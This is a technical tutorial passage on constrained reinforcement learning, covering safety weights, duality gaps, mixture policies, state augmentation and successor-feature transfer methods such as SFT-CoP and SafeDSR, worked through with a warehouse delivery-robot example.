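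A weighting guarantees that its best policy has the highest reward possible under a limit equal to that policy's own cost, but not under the limit the operator has in mind. Suppose a policy with reward $R$ and cost $C$ has the best possible score at some $\lambda \ge 0$. Any other policy, with reward $R'$ and cost $C'$, then satisfies $R' \le R + \lambda(C' - C)$. If $C' \le C$, then $R' \le R$. So Fast is the best policy for a limit of 8, and Cautious is the best for a limit of 1.

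### Mixing two policies to meet the limit

At $\lambda = 5/7$ Fast and Cautious tie, and so does any mixture policy that draws one of them at the start of each episode. If the robot draws Fast with probability $p$, its expected exposure is $8p + (1 - p) = 1 + 7p$, which equals 4 when $p = 3/7$. The expected number of deliveries is then

$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times 10 + \tfrac{4}{7} \times 5 = \tfrac{50}{7} \approx 7.14$$

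This is slightly more than Middle's 7, and the expected exposure is exactly 4. But in three episodes out of seven the robot follows Fast, with an expected exposure of 8. If the limit is meant to control wear on the robot's bumper, only the average may matter. Limiting only the average is less suitable for protecting people in the aisles, who face twice the permitted exposure whenever the draw picks Fast.

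Middle makes 0.14 fewer deliveries than mixing, or 2 percent, and has an expected exposure of 4 in every episode. Many designers would accept that loss. But SFOLS doesn't store Middle, so the designer would need a separate training run with an explicit limit to find it. In the coverage set of Fast, Cautious and Idle, the best single policy within the limit is Cautious, and mixing raises deliveries from 5 to 7.14.

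### Why mixtures close the duality gap

The general theory compares the best reward within a limit with an upper bound from the Lagrangian. For each safety weight, define

$$d(\lambda) = \max_\pi\ \big[R^\pi - \lambda(C^\pi - b)\big]$$

where $R^\pi$ and $C^\pi$ are the policy's expected total reward and cost. A policy within the limit has $C^\pi - b \le 0$, so its reward can't exceed $d(\lambda)$. For the robot, $d$ is 10 at $\lambda = 0$, 8 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 7.14 at $\lambda = 5/7$ and 8 again at $\lambda = 1$. The lowest value, 7.14, gives the tightest bound, and the weight that achieves it is the optimal safety weight $\lambda^*$.

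The duality gap is the difference between this bound and the best reward that a policy within the limit can collect. If the robot must pick one of its four policies, the best reward is Middle's 7 and the gap is 0.14. If it must pick from the coverage set, the gap is 2.14. If it can also use mixtures, the gap is zero.

Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on constrained Markov decision processes covers environments with finitely many states and actions. In these environments, the constrained problem becomes a linear program, and a linear program with a solution has no duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the same for continuous states and actions. The proof assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy that meets every limit with room to spare. The robot's Idle policy satisfies this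 condition.

Their proof asks how the best reward changes with the limit:

| Exposure limit | Most deliveries with one of the four policies | Most deliveries with mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.71 |
| 4 | 7 | 7.14 |
| 6 | 7 | 8.57 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 |

On a graph, the middle column is a staircase and the last column is a straight line with a slope of 5/7. Maximizing $R - \lambda C$ amounts to lowering a line of slope $\lambda$ from above until it touches the graph. It can touch the staircase at Fast or Cautious, but never at Middle, which lies below the straight line between them that mixtures can reach. The slope of that straight line is $\lambda^*$, so relaxing the limit by one unit of exposure gains the robot 5/7 of a delivery.

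To show that mixing always fills the dents, Paternain and colleagues use the occupation measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, p^\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these visits. The set of possible occupation measures is convex, so taking a weighted average of two policies' visits gives the visits of some third policy. The third policy's reward, cost and successor features are the same weighted average of the original two policies' values. For example, three sevenths of Fast's $(10, 8)$ plus four sevenths of Cautious's $(5, 1)$ gives $(7.14, 4)$.

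The result also holds approximately for neural network policies. If a network can match every policy's action probabilities in every state to within $\epsilon$, its occupation measure differs from the target by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 1. The largest possible difference is 2, so the bound only weakly constrains a particular network.

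### One random policy in place of a mixture

A robot doesn't have to draw a whole policy at the start of an episode. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains how a policy that chooses randomly in each state can produce the same visits. If $\nu(s,a)$ is the occupation measure of the mixture, the new policy uses the probabilities

$$\pi'(a|s) = \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \nu(s,a')}$$

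Suppose Fast makes two discounted visits per episode to a junction and always enters the corridor there, while Cautious makes one visit and always takes the side aisle. If Fast is drawn with probability $\frac{3}{7}$, an episode averages $\frac{3}{7} \times 2 = \frac{6}{7}$ of a visit that ends in the corridor and $\frac{4}{7} \times 1 = \frac{4}{7}$ of a visit that ends in the aisle. The new policy enters the corridor with probability 0.6, the corridor's share of those visits. When its probabilities in every other state are set the same way, its expected totals are again 7.14 deliveries and 4 units of exposure. An unlucky draw now affects one turn instead of a whole episode, which usually spreads exposure more evenly across runs.

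Szepesvári reports a result from Altman's book that, in a finite environment with $n$ limits, some optimal policy chooses randomly in at most $n$ states. With a single exposure limit, the agent can therefore act optimally while choosing randomly at no more than one junction.

But the probabilities depend on where episodes begin. In Szepesvári's example, an agent that starts on the left can stay there and score 0 on both reward and safety, or move right for a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the average safety score must not fall below zero. If half the episodes start on the left, the agent can always move right from there. If three quarters do, it has to stay in two thirds of them. So a change in where the robot usually starts can make it violate a limit even if its policy and $\lambda$ stay the same.

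Szepesvári also doubts that people will accept random choices in applications such as autonomous driving. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the choices reproducible, but someone would still have to explain why the vehicle took a risk on one trip and not on another. However, ruling out randomness can reduce the reward. In the left-right example with three quarters of the starts on the left, the best deterministic policy earns 0.25 and the best random one earns 0.5. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. For a short list of stored policies, this is easy because the designer can look up each policy's cost.

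### Why the optimal safety weight does not identify a policy

Even with zero duality gap, training on the reward $r - \lambda^* c$ can produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit. For the robot, the result could be Fast, which has twice the permitted exposure, or Cautious, which uses a quarter of the limit. The optimal weight $\lambda^*$ is 5/7 for every limit between 1 and 8, so the robot trains on the same reward whether the limit is 2 or 7.

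Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state the general fact that every optimal policy for the constrained problem maximizes the score at $\lambda^*$, but a policy that maximizes this score need not be optimal or even meet the limit. Their example is an agent that moves between a base and two regions. From the base it has to enter one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should spend as much of the rest as possible at the base.

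Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the problem. Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 point for each step at the base and $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ points for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, it returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. If the larger weight is above 1, it stays in the region with that weight forever. If both weights equal 1, all policies earn the same reward, so the weights don't determine which one to use.

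Such ties are common because a constrained problem often has only random optimal policies, while an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic one. Both kinds of policy must maximize the same score at $\lambda^*$, so they tie. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weights reduce a constrained problem to an ordinary one.

Learning the weight during training doesn't automatically solve this. The usual algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting $\lambda$, and it updates the policy faster. In 2019 Paternain and colleagues argued that such algorithms converge to the optimal solution under mild conditions. Two years later the same researchers showed that the policies may keep switching, even though their average behavior meets the limits. Stopping at an arbitrary step can therefore leave the designer with a policy like Fast.

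Szepesvári recommends the opposite, updating $\lambda$ faster than the policy. He simulated an agent with one state and two actions, where the solution is to use each action half the time. The action probability settled near one half when $\lambda$ changed faster, but kept swinging between its extremes when the policy changed faster. He adds that convergence was slow even in this simple case, and that he had not seen a complete analysis of the method.

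### Making the safety weight part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and use it to control the agent after training. During training, they draw many values of $\lambda$ and teach the agent a policy $\pi(s, \lambda)$ that maximizes the score for each one. Once the agent is at work, $\lambda$ is part of its state and changes with the costs it incurs. For a single cost, with one episode between updates, the rule is

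$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(C_k - b)\big\}$$

where $C_k$ is the cost in episode $k$ and $\eta$ is the step size.

Here is the robot with a step size of 0.1, in an idealized run where each episode's exposure equals the policy's expected exposure:

| Episode | λ at the start | Policy | Exposure | λ afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Fast | 8 | 0.8 |
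| 3 | 0.8 | Cautious | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Fast | 8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | Cautious | 1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | Fast | 8 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | Cautious | 1 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.7 | Fast | 8 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.1 | Cautious | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | Cautious | 1 | 0.5 |

After episode 10 the weight is back at 0.5, and the pattern from episodes 4 to 10 repeats. Three of those seven episodes use Fast, the same proportion as in the best mixture, although nobody calculated that proportion in advance.

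The weight serves as a memory of past overspending. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\eta(C_k - b)$, so after $K$ episodes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (C_k - b)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

After ten episodes, the robot's average exposure is 4.5. After 1,000 episodes, the average exceeds the limit by at most 0.011, because $\lambda$ never goes above 1.1. If the operator starts with $\lambda_0 = 1.1$ instead of zero, the running average never exceeds the limit in this idealized run. The rule also restricts how much a long period of low exposure can offset later exposure above the limit, because $\lambda$ stops falling at zero.

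Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that under such a rule the long-run average meets every limit with probability 1. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some policy stays strictly within every limit, and that measurements of a policy's average reward are unbiased. The average reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the largest amount by which a measured quantity can differ from its limit. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 4$, the robot could lose up to 0.8 deliveries per episode. A smaller step size $\eta$ reduces this possible loss but takes longer to bring an excessive cost back within its limit.

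In the main experiment, an agent on a plane had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. In the simpler problem with two regions, the usual method was also tested, which has to relearn its policy whenever $\lambda$ changes. After $\lambda$ crossed the value where the policy should have switched, it took roughly another 8,000 short runs to switch. An agent that has already learned a policy for every $\lambda$ switches at once, so it strays less from its requirements.

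Universal successor features already take the weighting as an input, so a designer who has trained such a model only needs to add the update rule. The rule uses measured exposure, so forecasting errors affect it less. But if the model's policy at high $\lambda$ still exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ keeps growing and average exposure never falls to the limit. The user also gives up control of the safety weight and sets the limit instead.

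None of this guarantees that a single episode stays within the limit, and five of the ten episodes in the table have twice the permitted exposure. A different kind of state augmentation tracks the cost within an episode, so that a robot with one unit of exposure left can take the side aisle. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state and lowers the reward when the agent breaks its constraint. The method handles limits on the expected total cost, the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold, and the average cost of the worst runs.

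According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), a 2022 method by Sootla and co-workers sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent exceeds the cost limit, to keep practically every run within it. The 2026 paper instead uses a bounded penalty, which makes it possible to prove bounds on lost reward and on violations over time. Successor features can represent a violation with the threshold feature described earlier, but with any finite weight on that feature, exceeding the limit is still worthwhile if it earns enough other reward.

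### Limits and the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. If that were true in the simplest sense, a designer could replace every safety limit with a suitable penalty.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too restrictive for problems with limits on expected totals, because combining the rewards isn't enough to solve them. A constrained problem can't, in general, be turned into an ordinary one with the same states and actions, though state augmentation gets around this by changing the states. He still favors research on single-reward methods, since an algorithm for constrained problems can use one repeatedly while it adjusts the weights. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to specify which requirements a goal must meet for the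 hypothesis to hold, rather than to accept or reject it.

Paternain and colleagues emphasize that weights and limits produce the same set of best trade-offs, while Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that the two formulations aren't equivalent. Both are right about the robot. At $\lambda = 5/7$, we can work out from the best score that 7.14 deliveries are possible within the limit, but not how the robot should behave to achieve them.

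### GPI protects the score but not the cost

So far the robot has followed one stored policy per episode. GPI instead combines actions from several policies, and its guarantee covers only the score. A small invented example shows how the combination can exceed a cost limit that every stored policy meets.

A robot passes through two rooms in succession. In each it can take a shortcut, which gains 2 points of reward and costs 3 units of exposure, or go the long way for nothing. Policy A takes the shortcut only in the first room, and policy B only in the second. Each has a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, within the limit of 4. There is no discounting. At $\lambda = 0.5$, GPI compares these forecasts:

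| Room and action | A's reward and cost | B's reward and cost | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First room, shortcut | 2, 3 | 4, 6 | **1.0** |
| First room, long way | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 0.5 |
| Second room, shortcut | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | **0.5** |
| Second room, long way | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The robot takes both shortcuts, for a reward of 4 and a cost of 6. Its score is 1, compared with 0.5 for either stored policy, so GPI's guarantee holds. The cost is twice that of either stored policy because, at this weight, each shortcut's reward exceeds its penalty. With ten rooms and ten policies that each take one shortcut, a robot using GPI would take all ten, at a cost of 30.

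When the robot reaches the second room, its forecast includes only the 3 units of cost still to come. An agent that compares this forecast with the full limit of 4 would approve the second shortcut, because it ignores the cost already incurred.

Raising $\lambda$ above 2/3 makes the robot avoid both shortcuts, and no weight makes it take exactly one. The best behavior within the cost limit is to take one shortcut every time and the other with probability 1/3, which gives an expected reward of 2.67 and an expected cost of 4.

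Feng and colleagues prove a version of the GPI theorem for constrained problems, but it only bounds how far the agent falls short in a weighted sum of reward and safety. Extra reward can still offset poor safety in that sum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within a cost limit.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, improve a policy in a way that does preserve the limit. They start from a policy that already meets it and assign an allowance $L(s)$ to each state, with $L(s_0) \le b$ at the start. A new policy may choose its actions only if

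$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a) + L(s')\big] \le L(s)$$

in every state. Adding up these inequalities along the route shows that the expected total cost can't exceed $L(s_0)$, and therefore can't exceed the limit.

In the example, suppose the designer starts from policy A and gives the first room an allowance of 4 and the second an allowance of 1. The shortcut in the first room costs 3 and leaves 1, so it passes the test. In the second room, the robot may take the shortcut with probability 1/3, because that makes the expected cost 1. This is the best behavior within the limit.

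A poor choice of allowances would make the robot too cautious. If the designer used policy A's future costs of 3 and 0 as allowances, the robot could never take the second shortcut. Chow and colleagues construct allowances with a linear program and show that their method always returns a policy within the limit. Their guarantee that the allowed policies include an optimal one requires the starting policy to be close enough to that optimal policy.

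### A sufficient safety weight

GPI's promise about the score does imply a bound on cost if the safety weight is high enough. The following algebra isn't a published theorem, but it takes only a few lines. Let $R_i$ and $C_i$ be the expected reward and cost of a stored policy $i$, measured from the same starting states as those of the GPI policy. With exact forecasts, the GPI theorem gives

$$R_{\text{GPI}} - \lambda C_{\text{GPI}} \ \ge\ R_i - \lambda C_i$$

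For $\lambda > 0$, rearranging this yields

$$C_{\text{GPI}} \ \le\ C_i + \frac{R_{\text{GPI}} - R_i}{\lambda}$$

GPI can therefore add at most $1/\lambda$ units of cost for each unit of reward it gains. In the two-room example, the bound is $3 + (4 - 2)/0.5 = 7$, and the actual cost is 6.

The designer doesn't know $R_{\text{GPI}}$ in advance but can replace it with $R_{\max}$, an upper limit on the reward of any policy at all. If policy $i$ meets the limit with room to spare, the GPI policy also meets it whenever

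$$\lambda \ \ge\ \frac{R_{\max} - R_i}{b - C_i}$$

For the robot, Fast is the best policy when exposure has no penalty, so $R_{\max} = 10$. The sufficient weight is $(10 - 5)/(4 - 1) = 5/3$ with Cautious as policy $i$, and $10/4 = 2.5$ with Idle. The condition has to hold for only one stored policy, so the designer can use the lower weight. Middle can't be used as policy $i$ because its exposure leaves no margin below the limit.

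The same argument covers any rule that scores at least as well as policy $i$, including set-max selection.

The weight of 5/3 is more than twice the 5/7 at which the robot's stored policies switch from Fast to Cautious. The extra margin covers untested combinations that GPI might produce. It doesn't reduce the robot's deliveries here, because Cautious is the best stored policy at both 1 and 5/3. A tighter limit of 1.5 does reduce them. The formula then gives a weight of 10 with Cautious and 6.67 with Idle. Idle is the best stored policy at both weights, so under set-max selection the robot would stay at its charging station, even though Cautious meets the limit and makes 5 deliveries.

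The sufficient weight also changes when users adjust other weights. If a user doubles the value of a delivery, the reward difference doubles and the robot needs $\lambda \ge 10/3$. A second cost raises the requirement too, because GPI may accept more exposure in order to save on the other cost. Let the second cost be energy, with a weight $\mu$, and let $E_i \ge 0$ be policy $i$'s expected energy use. Since energy use can't fall below zero, the condition becomes

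$$\lambda \ \ge\ \frac{R_{\max} - R_i + \mu E_i}{b - C_i}$$

If Cautious uses 6 units of energy and $\mu = 1$, the robot needs a safety weight of $11/3$. A fixed minimum for $\lambda$ therefore keeps the robot within the cost limit only if the designer also restricts the other weights.

Forecasting errors raise the requirement again. Suppose the forecasts of reward and cost are each off by at most $\epsilon$ in every state and for every action. The combined score is then off by at most $\epsilon(1+\lambda)$, the same factor that Feng and colleagues have in their bound. GPI can lose up to $2\epsilon(1+\lambda)/(1-\gamma)$ in score, so the cost bound becomes

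$$C_{\text{GPI}} \ \le\ C_i + \frac{R_{\max} - R_i}{\lambda} + \frac{2\epsilon(1+\lambda)}{\lambda(1-\gamma)}$$

Write $K = 2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda \ \ge\ \frac{R_{\max} - R_i + K}{b - C_i - K} \qquad \text{if } K < b - C_i$$

Here $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the true values for policy $i$, so the designer should measure them in supervised runs or add a margin for their own errors. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and Cautious as policy $i$, the robot needs these weights:

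| Largest forecasting error ε | K | Sufficient safety weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.86 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.015 or more | 3 or more | none |

At an error of 0.01, the required weight is already above 5, the weight at which Idle overtakes Cautious. At errors of 0.015 or more, the inequality can't guarantee the limit at any weight, because a higher $\lambda$ also magnifies the errors in the cost forecast. The bound assumes the worst error in every state, so the actual cost may be much lower.

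## Setting the safety weight for a new task, cost or limit

An operator who changes the task, cost or limit usually has to find a new safety weight. Suppose the delivery robot starts carrying glass. A delivery is now worth 2 points, each unit of hazard exposure counts as 1.5 units of cost, and the cost limit is still 4. The task weights become $(2, 0)$ and the cost weights become $(0, 1.5)$, so the operator can score the stored policies straight away.

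| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 5/7 | Score at λ = 20/21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 12 | **11.43** | **8.57** |
| Middle | 14 | 6 | 9.71 | 8.29 |
| Cautious | 10 | 1.5 | 8.93 | **8.57** |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fast and Cautious used to tie at a safety weight of 5/7. They now tie at 20/21, so at 5/7 the agent chooses Fast, whose cost is three times the limit. Changing the task alone also raises the weight at which they tie. With deliveries worth 2 points and the original cost weights, it would be 10/7.

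### A new task and a new cost

Feng and colleagues designed Successor Feature Transfer for Constrained Policies (SFT-CoP) for agents that face a new task and a new cost in a familiar environment. The agent keeps the policies it learned on earlier tasks, together with their successor features, and proceeds as follows:

1. Obtain the new $\mathbf{w}_r$ and $\mathbf{w}_c$. If nobody can state them, fit them to a small amount of new experience.
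2. Multiply each stored policy's successor features by both vectors to get its expected reward $R_i$ and expected cost $C_i$.
3. Starting from $\lambda = 0$, find the stored policy with the best score, raise $\lambda$ if that policy exceeds the limit and lower it if the policy stays below. Repeat until $\lambda$ settles.
4. Act by GPI with the resulting weight.

For a cost with limit $b$, step 3 alternates between two formulas:

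$$i_t = \arg\max_i\ \big[R_i - \lambda_t (C_i - b)\big], \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_t + \eta_t\,(C_{i_t} - b)\big\}$$

The second is the dual step, which is the previous section's update rule with forecast costs in place of measured ones. Its step sizes $\eta_t$ have to shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit. The robot can use $\eta_t = 0.2/t$:

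| Step | λ before | Best stored policy | Cost minus limit | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 8 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.60 | Cautious | −2.5 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.35 | Cautious | −2.5 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.18 | Cautious | −2.5 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1.06 | Cautious | −2.5 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.96 | Cautious | −2.5 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.88 | Fast | 8 | 1.10 |

The weight keeps crossing 20/21 in smaller and smaller steps and converges to it. The robot doesn't have to move while this happens, because every number comes from stored forecasts.

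Feng and colleagues prove that the weight converges if the agent can mix its stored policies and some mixture meets the limit. But GPI doesn't mix policies, so the designer still needs the margin from the previous section, or an explicit mixture, to be confident of meeting the limit.

The estimate also depends on which policies the agent has stored. With only Fast and Idle, step 3 would converge to 5/3, although the right weight for the full set is 20/21. With only Fast and Middle, both costs exceed the limit, so every update raises $\lambda$, which never converges. An operator who sees this should train a safer policy.

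Feng and colleagues' published formula for the dual step contains an error, so anyone implementing the method should rederive it. The formula adjusts $\lambda$ by the chosen policy's expected reward minus the threshold, and the proofs in Feng, Zhang and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* repeat this. The derivative of the score with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(C_i - b)$, so the step needs the expected cost instead of the expected reward. In one of their test environments, where the threshold is almost zero, the printed formula would hold $\lambda$ at zero whenever some stored policy earned a positive reward. The experiments had fewer failures with estimated weights than with a weight of zero, so they presumably used the expected cost. The README for the code repository, Feng, Zhang and colleagues' *SFT CoP*, lists the code as coming soon and doesn't give the formula. Feng and colleagues'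 project page also has a minimum over actions where GPI needs a maximum.

The best weight can differ from state to state, so SFT-CoP repeats the estimate during a run, either in every state or at intervals to save computation. The published algorithm uses the same threshold each time, so it doesn't account for the cost already incurred, as in the earlier two-room example. If the limit is meant to cover the whole run, the designer should subtract the cost so far before each new estimate. With discounting, they also have to divide the remainder by $\gamma^t$ after $t$ steps, because each forecast restarts the discounting at the current state.

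### The bound on lost score

Proposition 1 in the paper bounds how far the GPI policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy for the new problem. Let $\lambda^*$ be the optimal safety weight, $\tilde\lambda$ the estimate, and $Q_\lambda = Q_r - \lambda(Q_c - b)$ the combined score. The subscript $i$ marks the weights of an earlier task. For a cost between 0 and 1 per step, the bound reads

$$Q_{\lambda^*}^{\pi^*} - Q_{\tilde\lambda}^{\pi} \le \min_i \Big\{\tfrac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\lVert\mathbf{w}_r - \mathbf{w}_{r,i}\rVert + \phi_{\max}\lVert\lambda^*\mathbf{w}_c - \lambda_i^*\mathbf{w}_{c,i}\rVert + |\lambda^* - \tilde\lambda| + \epsilon(1+\tilde\lambda)\Big) + 2b\,|\lambda^* - \lambda_i^*|\Big\}$$

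The paper omits a closing bracket here. The version in the supplement puts the last term outside the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$, as the proof requires.

The last column below gives each term's contribution when the robot moves from parcels to glass. It assumes $\gamma = 0.99$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$, a weight estimate that is 0.1 too high and a forecasting error of 0.001.

| Term | Source of the loss | Contribution |
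|---|---|---|
| $\lVert\mathbf{w}_r - \mathbf{w}_{r,i}\rVert$ | The new task differs from the old one | 200 |
| $\lVert\lambda^*\mathbf{w}_c - \lambda_i^*\mathbf{w}_{c,i}\rVert$ | The new cost, or its importance relative to reward, differs | 143 |
| $\lvert\lambda^* - \tilde\lambda\rvert$ | The agent acts on a wrong estimate of the safety weight | 20 |
| $\epsilon(1+\tilde\lambda)$ | The forecasts of reward and cost are wrong | 0.4 |
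| $2b\,\lvert\lambda^* - \lambda_i^*\rvert$ | The same limit was easier or harder to meet in the old task | 1.9 |

The total is about 365, while no stored policy earns more than 20. Like the earlier GPI bounds, this one is better for showing what affects the loss than for predicting a particular robot's loss. The third term is new. When $\lambda$ changes, the score changes by that difference times $Q_c - b$, a factor that can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. A small error in the weight can therefore cause a large loss over a long run.

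The bound is the same for overestimates and underestimates of $\lambda$ of equal size, but they affect safety differently. Cautious is the best stored policy at an estimate of 1.05, and Fast is the best at 0.85. An operator who cares more about staying within the limit than about deliveries should prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low.

An agent can have zero loss and still exceed the limit. In the glass task, the best mixture within the limit earns a reward of 12.38. At a weight of 20/21, Fast's combined score is $20 - \frac{20}{21} \times 8$, which is also 12.38. Fast therefore has zero loss, but its cost is three times the limit.

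### How SFT-CoP performed

Feng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments, with ten runs in each.

| | Four-Room | Reacher | SafetyGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Collects objects on a 13 × 13 grid | Two-jointed arm that reaches for a target | Robot that can press buttons on its way to a goal |
| What changes between tasks | Values of the objects | Position of the target | Values of two buttons |
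| Training tasks | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| Steps per task | 20,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost | 0.1 in a trap | 0.1 in an unsafe region | 1 for entering a trap |
| Cost limit | 0.000005 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

In some tasks, the reward and the limit conflict directly. In half of the Reacher tasks, the target is at the center of an unsafe region with a radius of 0.06. An arm that stops at the edge of this region still earns 0.76 per step, compared with 1 at the target. In SafetyGym, one of the two buttons is inside a trap, and in two of the four tasks that button is worth more than twice as much as the safe one.

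The researchers compared SFT-CoP with two other methods that reuse successor features. One adds the cost to the reward and applies plain GPI, and the other penalizes the variance of the return. They also tested two constrained methods without transfer, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and primal-dual Q-learning. All three transfer methods earned more reward as they saw more tasks, and SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures. The two methods without transfer did not converge in the time available. On Reacher, for example, CPO needed about 350,000 steps to learn a safe policy, three and a half times the allowance for one task.

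Much of SFT-CoP's remaining failure count came from the random actions the agent took to explore during training. When the experimenters switched exploration off after 64 of the Four-Room tasks, failures almost stopped. They also tested limits of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 in the same environment. The agent failed less often under tighter limits, and its predicted costs matched the limits. A version that estimated $\lambda$ but didn't apply GPI across the stored policies failed about as often and collected less reward. In that test, the safety benefit therefore came mainly from the weight $\lambda$, while GPI improved task performance.

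In Four-Room, estimated safety weights led to fewer failures than fixed weights of 0 and 1. Estimating the weight less often led to more failures, but still fewer than either fixed weight.

A fixed weight of 1 is a weak baseline here because it lowers the score by only 0.1 for each step in a trap, while an object can be worth up to 1 and the goal is worth 2. SFT-CoP's first dual step in this environment has a size of 1,000, so a stored policy with a cost of 0.1 raises the weight from 0 to about 100. Each step in a trap then lowers the score by 10. Because the limit is practically zero, a large fixed weight might have done just as well. The experiment shows that the weight matters, but not that the agent can finely balance reward and cost.

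The traps and unsafe regions also stay in the same places throughout, so these tests measure transfer to new tasks with the cost unchanged. The theory covers new cost weights too, but a designer who plans to change them should test such changes separately. The method needs a finite set of actions, so the experimenters replaced the two robots' continuous controls with a few discrete choices.

### A new cost for an agent already at work

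Sometimes the hazards move while the task stays the same, as when the warehouse reroutes its forklifts. In July 2026, Girstl and colleagues proposed the Safe Deep Successor Representation (SafeDSR) for this case. It learns a single policy and updates only the parts of the agent that depend on the cost.

As described earlier, its features have to predict reward and cost and also reconstruct the state and action. One loss trains them together with the task and cost weights:

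$$L_\phi = 0.25\,(r - \phi\cdot\mathbf{w}_r)^2 + 10\,(c - \phi\cdot\mathbf{w}_c)^2 + 5\,\lVert (s,a) - g(\phi)\rVert^2$$

The network $g$ does the reconstruction, while temporal-difference learning trains the successor features separately. The update uses the next action $a'$ with the highest value of $\psi\cdot\mathbf{w}_r - \lambda\,\psi\cdot\mathbf{w}_c$, and the agent follows the same rule when it acts. The safety weight $\lambda$ therefore affects training only through the choice of actions. The comparison method, SafeDQN, instead trains a standard value network on $r - \lambda c$, so a large change in $\lambda$ makes all its values outdated.

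At the end of each episode, a simple controller adjusts the weight using the update rule from the previous section, with a step size of 0.001 and the episode's undiscounted cost. In the experiments the limit was 5, so an episode with a cost of 15 raised $\lambda$ by 0.01. The agent lost 0.01 points for every step it took, so with a weight of 0.01, it lost twice as many points for a step in a hazardous cell as for an ordinary one. The controller stayed off for the first 100,000 steps so that the agent could find the goal before penalties discouraged it from exploring.

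### The safe goal rate

Girstl and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated maze with one, two or three rooms. The agent earned 1 point at the goal and incurred a cost of 1 for each step in a hazardous cell. They judged it by the safe goal rate, the share of episodes in which it reached the goal and stayed within the cost limit. They ran each method with ten random seeds for 500,000 steps.

| | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms |
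|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDSR's safe goal rate | about 70% | over 60% | over 30% |
| SafeDSR's final cost, mean over seeds | 5.4 | 3.5 | 26.0 |
| SafeDSR's final cost, mean of the middle half of seeds | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

In one room, two methods with a more elaborate controller for $\lambda$ had rates above 80 percent, compared with 70 percent for SafeDSR and roughly the same for SafeDQN. The more elaborate controllers also respond to how long the cost has exceeded the limit and how fast the cost is changing. Girstl and colleagues suggest that SafeDSR could use this kind of controller too.

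SafeDSR reached the goal safely far more often than the other methods in the larger mazes. With two rooms, its typical count during training was about 2,140, compared with 98 for SafeDQN and fewer than 10 for every other method. With three rooms, its typical count was 682, and the other methods almost never succeeded.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Girstl and colleagues tuned SafeDSR but ran the established methods with their default settings. SafeDSR also made ten updates at each training step and used twice SafeDQN's batch size, so the two differed in more than their use of successor features. With longer training, SafeDQN reached a much higher rate in two rooms. The other methods improved little with five times as many steps, and the researchers suspect poor exploration held them back. SafeDSR and SafeDQN still chose a random action a quarter of the time at the end of training, which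 helped them find a way around the hazards.

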